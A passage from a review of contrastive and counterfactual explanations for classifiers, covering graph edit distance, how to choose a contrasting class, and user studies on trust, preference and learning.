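Finding the minimal edits requires deciding which objects correspond, as structural alignment does. Relabelling an object indicates an alignable difference, and adding or removing one indicates a nonalignable difference.

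Take the earlier arch, with a wedge resting on two bricks, and the pile with a brick resting on two wedges. If every edit costs 1, the costs of two possible matches are as follows:

| The arch's lintel corresponds to | Shapes changed | "Supports" links removed or added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brick on top | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One of the wedges underneath | 1 | 4 | 5 |

In the second match, both of the arch's links point to the wrong block, so the edits have to remove them and add two others. The match by role has the lower total, as structure-mapping theory would predict. But if changing a shape has a weight of 3 instead of 1, the match by shape has the lower total, 7 against 9. Graph edit distance gives no extra weight to large, connected systems of relations, so it favours matches by role only if breaking relations has a high enough weight.

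The edit costs can also reflect what the labels mean. *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations* (Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of finding the edits and takes the distances between concepts from existing databases of how concepts are related, so changing a cat into a dog can cost less than changing it into a car.

Computing exact graph edit distance is NP-hard, so both articles use neural networks to speed up the search. *U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026) also describes a much faster alternative, which treats an image as a set of concepts but loses the relations that a class such as "arch" depends on.

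Using graphs doesn't ensure that an edited object makes sense. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) includes a reference method that tries every combination of up to two added and two removed links until the class changes. Its explanations are small by design but often implausible. Edits can be more realistic if they turn the original graph into the graph of a real photograph, but the minimal edits may then include incidental differences between the two scenes.

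### Choosing among many small changes

Minimality rules out only changes that contain something unnecessary, so many candidates may remain. For photographs of cars, one search method that Canizales and colleagues tried found an average of about 1,600 contrastive explanations per image. Another method, with the same classifier and the same way of erasing concepts, found about eight. A user who sees one explanation can't tell how many others the program could have given.

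The researchers therefore favour explanations that apply to many images of the same class, much as participants preferred broad patterns in the experiments with glorps and drents. In each of the four cases they describe in detail, at least one way of erasing concepts yielded five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones, although this is partly to be expected, because a long combination is less likely to recur exactly.

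Another option is to summarise all the explanations. Cuartas Granada and colleagues score each feature by the share of sufficient reasons that contain it. For the loan applicant, the absence of debts, the job and the savings each score 50%. These equal scores conceal that every change leading to refusal includes acquiring debts, whereas the applicant could lose either the job or the savings and still get the loan.

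The same fact and foil can need different explanations because members of a class differ. For example, the best answer to "why a 0 rather than a 1?" depends on the shape of the zero. *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that turns zeros into ones. For wide zeros, it adds a vertical stroke in the middle and weakens the loop. For medium-width zeros, it suppresses the loop more strongly and leaves a dominant stroke. Narrow zeros already resemble a vertical line, so it removes nearly all of the loop.

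### Changes that are not reasons

In the study by Canizales and colleagues, one of the five most widely applicable explanations for "ship" combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". The most widely applicable explanations for fields of annual crops in satellite images included "fairy" and "coal". The researchers used a language model to assess which concepts were relevant to each class, and found that a considerable share of the explanations were only partly plausible.

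Such an explanation can help find faults, because it may show that the classifier relies on something irrelevant. But the direction labelled "sausage" might also capture something that ships have, such as a long, rounded shape. Erasing the direction would change the output in either case, so the experiment can't show whether the fault is in the classifier or the label.

A change can also involve a sensible feature without being a reason for the object's class. A counterfactual search performs Lavelle and colleagues' test of making the fact like the foil in one respect, but the outcome it measures is the program's answer rather than the object's actual class. In the medical example, the disease causes the symptoms, so medicine that brought the patient's blood pressure down to normal would change the diagnosis from type 2 to type 1 but wouldn't change the disease.

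For molecules, the changes are more likely to be reasons, because a compound's structure determines which receptors it blocks. But Lamens and Bajorath calculated the pyrroline ring's effect on the classifier's prediction, using virtual compounds. To find out whether the ring makes the compound selective, a chemist would have to synthesise the altered version and measure its potency against both receptors.

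## Choosing the contrasting class, and what users gain

Lamens and Bajorath named a foil before they looked for replacements in a molecule. Users often ask only why a program chose a class, so the program has to supply the foil. Most of the authors Miller reviews on this point think people are good at inferring an unstated foil. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the choice far from trivial for a classifier, because the foil includes only some of the alternatives to the fact.

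### Four ways to choose a foil

Suppose a program classifies a photograph of a zebra in tall grass. It gives "zebra" a probability of 0.6, "tiger" 0.3 and "horse" 0.1. In earlier tests, its most common mistake with zebras was to label them horses. The person looking at the photograph thinks the animal may be an okapi, a relative of the giraffe with striped legs and hindquarters. Four common ways of choosing a foil then give three different answers:

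| Method | Foil | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up class | Tiger | The user is considering the class with the second-highest score |
| Class most often confused with the fact | Horse | The program confuses classes that look alike |
| Neighbour in a class hierarchy | Horse | People compare things of the same general kind |
| Answer the user expected | Okapi | Someone knows or can predict what the user had in mind |

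Hooves explain why the animal is a zebra rather than a tiger, and stripes explain why it isn't a horse. To someone who expected an okapi, the program would have to point out that the stripes also cover the neck and shoulders.

The runner-up is easy to find and depends on the photograph. It suits an engineer who wants to know what nearly changed the decision. But when a program gives one class nearly all the probability, the runner-up may have a probability of 0.0002 and the next class 0.0001, so a tiny change to the photograph could change the foil and the explanation.

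A confusion matrix, which counts how often a program mistakes each class for each other class, gives a more stable choice. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, use one to find the three classes that a network most often confuses with the fact. Their heatmaps contrast the fact with the average of the three, so a user can't tell which class a highlighted region counts against. A network can also frequently confuse classes that don't resemble each other. *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification* (2026), which studies networks that can give one photograph several labels, lists ambiguous data, wrong labels and things that often appear together as other causes of confusion. For example, a network might confuse "person" with "bicycle" because many photographs show both, in which case an explanation of how they differ would be correct but unnecessary.

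Hierarchies avoid this problem because people build them from the meanings of the classes. ImageNet takes its hierarchy from WordNet, a database of how words are related, and *Contrastive Concept Importance* used it to move the foil further from the fact in steps. However, the classes closest in meaning are not always the ones people confuse. A dolphin looks more like a shark than like a bat, but a zoological hierarchy groups it with the bat. A hierarchy may also leave many candidates for the foil, since ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog.

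The most relevant foil is the answer the user expected, which the program has to find out. It can ask, if the user has an answer in mind. It can use the correct class, but only if someone already knows it, as when researchers examine a known mistake. For example, *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) examines why a network labelled a cactus wren as a roadrunner. Its method traces the preference for "roadrunner" to the bird's head and finds that the feet would have been the main evidence for "cactus wren". A program can also predict what a typical user would say, but it will sometimes be wrong about a particular person. Even if it correctly predicts that the user expected "okapi", it can't explain the contrast if it has no class for okapis.

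After the contrasting class, or foil, is named, an explanation method must still select which version of that class to compare the object with. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018) trains a decision tree to separate the foil from everything else. It finds the leaf, or endpoint, that the object reaches, and then the closest leaf that predicts the foil. The explanation consists of the conditions that lead to the second leaf but not the first. The method compares the object with the version of the foil nearest to it in the tree, which may not be the typical example that a user would imagine.

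### Close foils and distant foils

Lipton thought a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Students tested by Gentner and Markman also listed more differences for similar pairs than for dissimilar ones. Both are reasons to choose a foil that is similar to the fact.

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example of how a distant foil can make an explanation less informative. A network classified a photograph as a bull mastiff, leaving 999 other classes as possible foils. Most of them, even minibus, produced the same explanation, the dog's face. Although a bull mastiff differs from a minibus in many ways, a user learns little more from this explanation than that the animal is a dog. When the foil was a boxer, a similar breed, the explanation picked out a difference in the snout.

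A foil can also be so similar to the class being explained that the available vocabulary cannot distinguish them. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) uses a collection of bird photographs for which people had recorded each bird's attributes. The two most similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, have identical lists of most likely attributes, so a program limited to those lists could not explain why a bird was a bunting rather than a grosbeak. Birdwatchers can, because a grosbeak has a bigger and heavier beak. The researchers therefore marked the beaks in the photographs instead of relying on the lists. Choosing a less similar species as the foil would also have produced an answer, but it would not have explained why the bird was not a grosbeak.

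Even with a rich vocabulary, a network may use nearly the same evidence for both classes, as it did for beagles and foxhounds. Williamson and colleagues' method shows how little could remain. Let g be the gradient of the fact's score and m the average gradient for the three foils. The method keeps only the part of g at right angles to m:

remainder = g − [(g · m) / (m · m)] × m

If g and m point in the same direction, nothing remains and the heatmap is blank. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 heatmaps and found none in which the remainder was less than a ten-thousandth of the length of g. None of those heatmaps was blank, then, but one based on only 1% of the original gradient would still have passed this check.

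They also compared heatmaps for the top two classes on the same photograph, using the highest-ranked 5% of pixels in each. With GradCAM, they could show that the typical overlap was below half for only one of four networks. With their own method, they could show this for all four. This is partly a result of the method's design, because the runner-up is often one of the classes whose evidence it removes.

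Removing the evidence that two classes share can leave out much of the reason for the label when the foil is close. When Williamson and colleagues deleted the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest, the confidence of one network, VGG, fell by 0.132 with their contrastive method and by 0.154 with LayerCAM, an ordinary heatmap method. They explain that the features that best separate two classes are not always the ones that contribute most to the network's confidence.

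As *Contrastive Concept Importance* found, deleting a network's top concepts has a more specific effect on a pair of classes when the foil is more distant. The study calculated this from the change in the pair's margin and the change in a broader contrast, such as dogs against everything else:

specificity = change in pair margin / (change in pair margin + change in broader contrast)

A distant foil can produce a higher specificity without giving more insight. Suppose that deleting a concept lowers the score for "bull mastiff" by 3 and the score for "boxer" by 2.5, leaves "minibus" unchanged, and lowers the dog contrast by 3. The specificity is 0.5/3.5 = 0.14 against the boxer and 3/6 = 0.50 against the minibus. The concept is mostly evidence for dogs in both cases, but its specificity is higher against the minibus because evidence for dogs also separates a dog from a minibus.

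The conflict between close and distant foils is smaller than it seems, because "close" has two meanings. Two classes can be close both for people, who can align them and state many differences, and for a network, which may use only a few of those differences. A short explanation is then accurate, and it shows that the network barely separates the two classes, which anyone checking the network needs to know. A user who wants to learn about birds also needs the other differences, which have to come from a description of the birds.

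### Preference and perceived understanding

The best-supported benefit of contrastive explanations is that they can help people learn to make decisions on their own. One small study also found that they increased trust. People do not consistently prefer contrastive explanations or feel that they understand them better. In the largest test of decisions made with a program's help, people were no more accurate with contrastive explanations than with ordinary ones.

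Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, studied preference with 698 adults in the United States. Each person read about one of six automated decisions, such as a refused loan or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it. For the loan, these were:

| Explanation | Compares the applicant with | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nobody | All causes |
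| Counterfactual | The same applicant with a higher income | Few causes |
| Contrast with another person | A customer who got a loan | Few causes |
| Contrast with the past | The same applicant two years ago, who got a loan | Few causes |
| Brief similar case | A similar customer who was also refused | Few causes |
| Full similar case | A similar customer who was also refused | All causes |

A loan application is either approved or denied, so the foil for a denial is always approval. The three contrastive explanations differ in whose approval they compare the denial with: the applicant's in an imagined situation, another person's, or the applicant's own at an earlier time. They roughly match the three types of contrast that Van Bouwel and Weber distinguished.

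Overall, people ranked the complete explanation highest for detail, understandability, usefulness, trust and general preference, but found it harder to tell which parts of it were important. The results depended on the decision. For the loan, the counterfactual and the contrast with another customer were the most popular. The contrast with another patient did about as well as the complete explanation for a medical warning, as did the contrast with an earlier trip for a late arrival time. These ratings suggest that contrast is more effective for urgent decisions and for those with a winner and a loser, although the article's discussion describes it as less effective for them.

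In written comments, 77 people mentioned the comparisons. Thirteen disliked all the comparisons, 14 disliked comparison with other people, and 17 liked comparison with typical or similar people. So even if a program uses the right foil class, it can annoy users by choosing the wrong person to represent that class.

Ahn and colleagues measured only how well people thought they understood. The complete explanations were also fairly short, since each loan decision involved only a handful of facts. A contrastive explanation saves more reading when the complete explanation is long. For a network that uses hundreds of concepts, a complete explanation might be too long for anyone to want to read.

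*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are for programs that choose actions. In one example, a program whose goal is to get coffee from the kitchen fetches its own staff card. A full explanation lists six beliefs, desires and preferences. Explaining why the program didn't borrow a colleague's card takes only two, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten items.

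The same study analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. They preferred the shorter, contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. People who had seen only one kind of explanation did not rate the contrastive ones as better in quality or closer to the right level of detail. Contrast improved perceived understanding in only one situation (p = 0.041), which could easily be chance with six tests.

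A badly chosen foil may account for one of the situations where people preferred the full explanation. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it in the air. The explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip because this was true of both methods. People who had never thought of tossing the pancake probably wanted to know why the robot flipped it at that moment. The study recommends letting users name the foil.

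### Trust

The study of the robot and the drone randomly assigned people to see full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Contrast led to higher trust than full explanations did:

| System | Median trust, contrastive | Median trust, full | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.50 | 3.00 | 0.009 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 0.042 |

In two of the six situations, contrastive explanations also made people more confident that the system had done the right thing. But neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust, rated from 1 to 5, than no explanation. In two other situations, people who saw a full explanation were less confident in the system than people who saw none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). The study suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence. If so, part of the advantage of contrastive explanations is that they are short, and a brief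 explanation without a foil might do as well, but the experiment did not test one.

The result is also less certain because the study excluded 27 people whose answers to two sets of questions about trust disagreed, and trust was one of the main outcomes. Both systems were trustworthy, so the experiment can't show whether contrast would also make people trust a system that was wrong. Williamson and colleagues cite HIVE, a 2021 study in which visual explanations increased people's trust even when a model had made a mistake.

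Another experiment, on self-driving cars, suggests that contrastive explanations have a practical benefit that a trust rating would not measure. Omeiza and co-authors, cited in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, found that people who received contrastive explanations understood no more than people who received ordinary ones, but were better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

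### Decisions with help and without it

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested whether contrastive explanations help people make decisions with a program and later without one (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 2025). Participants chose which of seven exercises would best suit a fictional person. One such person, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. The program suggests pilates. The ordinary explanation is that pilates suits her fitness, goals and preferences. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

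To find the foil, the researchers first trained a model on exercises that ordinary people had chosen without help. It scores each exercise by how well it fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, with weights that reflect how much people care about each. The foil is the exercise with the highest score other than the program's own suggestion. A second set of weights comes from an expert's choices, and the program uses these to find the relevant differences:

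difference on an aspect = expert's weight × (fit of the fact − fit of the foil)

Attribution methods use the same subtraction for a linear classifier. If both exercises fit Natalie equally well on some aspect, that aspect gets zero, so the explanation omits it. GPT-4 then turns the remaining differences into sentences.

The analysis included 628 of the 800 people who took part. They made five decisions alone, 14 with help and another five alone. One group saw contrastive explanations with the predicted foil, and another saw them with a random exercise as the foil. A third group gave an answer first, and the program used that answer as the foil. The last two groups saw ordinary explanations or had no help. The percentages below take account of how well people did at the start:

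| Group | Correct alone afterwards | Correct during the 14 tasks | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| User's own answer as foil | 43% | 57% | 60% |
| Random foil | 41% | 54% | 53% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| No help | 32% | 31% | |

People who saw the predicted foil did better on their own afterwards than people who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02, d = 0.35). They did not do significantly better than people who saw a random foil (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that most of the seven exercises suited the fictional people to some extent, so even a random foil was often worth considering. In medicine, a random alternative would usually be absurd.

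Surprisingly, using each person's own answer as the foil worked no better than using a predicted answer. One possible reason is that people in the own-answer group who already agreed with the program received an ordinary explanation, so the group saw fewer contrasts. This group also felt less competent and less free to choose than the group with the predicted foil. If a program can predict typical mistakes, it may be able to teach people without making them commit to an answer first.

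Contrastive explanations did not make assisted decisions more accurate. The program was right in ten of the 14 tasks, or 71%, so people in every group would have done better by always following its advice. When it was wrong, people with help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without help on the same tasks. Contrastive explanations did not significantly reduce this harm.

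The experiment's design may have made wrong advice harder to resist. When the program was wrong, the researchers chose another wrong exercise as the foil, so people compared two bad options. In real use, the program couldn't detect its own mistakes, so the foil would sometimes be the right answer, and the explanation would give users reasons to reject it. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to that. In a fact-checking study that Buçinca and colleagues cite, people relied less on a language model's mistakes when they saw evidence both for and against a claim, whereas a contrastive explanation of this kind only argues for the program's choice.

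The results also show why researchers need to measure learning and trust separately. How much people learned was unrelated to how competent they felt. People who scored higher on a measure of connection to the program, which included trust, were more likely to follow its wrong advice (r = 0.22).

The benefit may depend on the user too. With the predicted foil, people who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for people who scored low. The two groups differed by only two or three percentage points with ordinary explanations or no help. The experiment tested people immediately after the tasks, so the gain may not last.

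### Learning to tell two classes apart

Recognising a bird is a more typical classification task than choosing an exercise, which involves several competing goals. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) tested whether a network could teach people to distinguish two species. Learners guessed the species in each photograph, and after a mistake they saw which regions distinguished the bird from one of the other species. The program chose a second photograph in which the bird's body parts were in the positions most similar to those in the first. That should make the birds easier to align, as it did for Hoyos and Gentner's towers.

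On a later test, learners who had seen these comparisons got 78.77% right, compared with 74.29% for those who had seen GradCAM heatmaps for a single species and 71.09% for those who had seen no explanations. The groups ranked as expected, but the differences were not statistically significant. The advantage over no explanation reached only the 87% confidence level, and the advantage over GradCAM only 51%. A second study found a larger gap between comparisons and no explanation, 72.4% against 61.7%.

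*SCOUT* (2020) overstates the earlier method's results by describing it as much more effective than simply telling learners whether they were right. *SCOUT*'s own version highlighted the distinguishing regions more precisely, so that learners couldn't rely on cues elsewhere in the picture. Its results, after a learning stage with ten pairs of birds, suggested that such explanations can help non-experts.

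These experiments used the learner's own mistake as the foil, but they included only two species, so no other foil was possible. They therefore can't show whether a learner who confuses a bunting with a grosbeak would benefit more from contrasting those two than from contrasting the bunting with a sparrow.

Learning to recognise birds is also different from learning how a network classifies them. A network may separate two species by the background or the shape of a branch, and an explanation that shows this would help people predict the network's mistakes without helping them recognise a bird. When Yin and Neubig asked students to predict a language model's choices, contrastive explanations helped only slightly.
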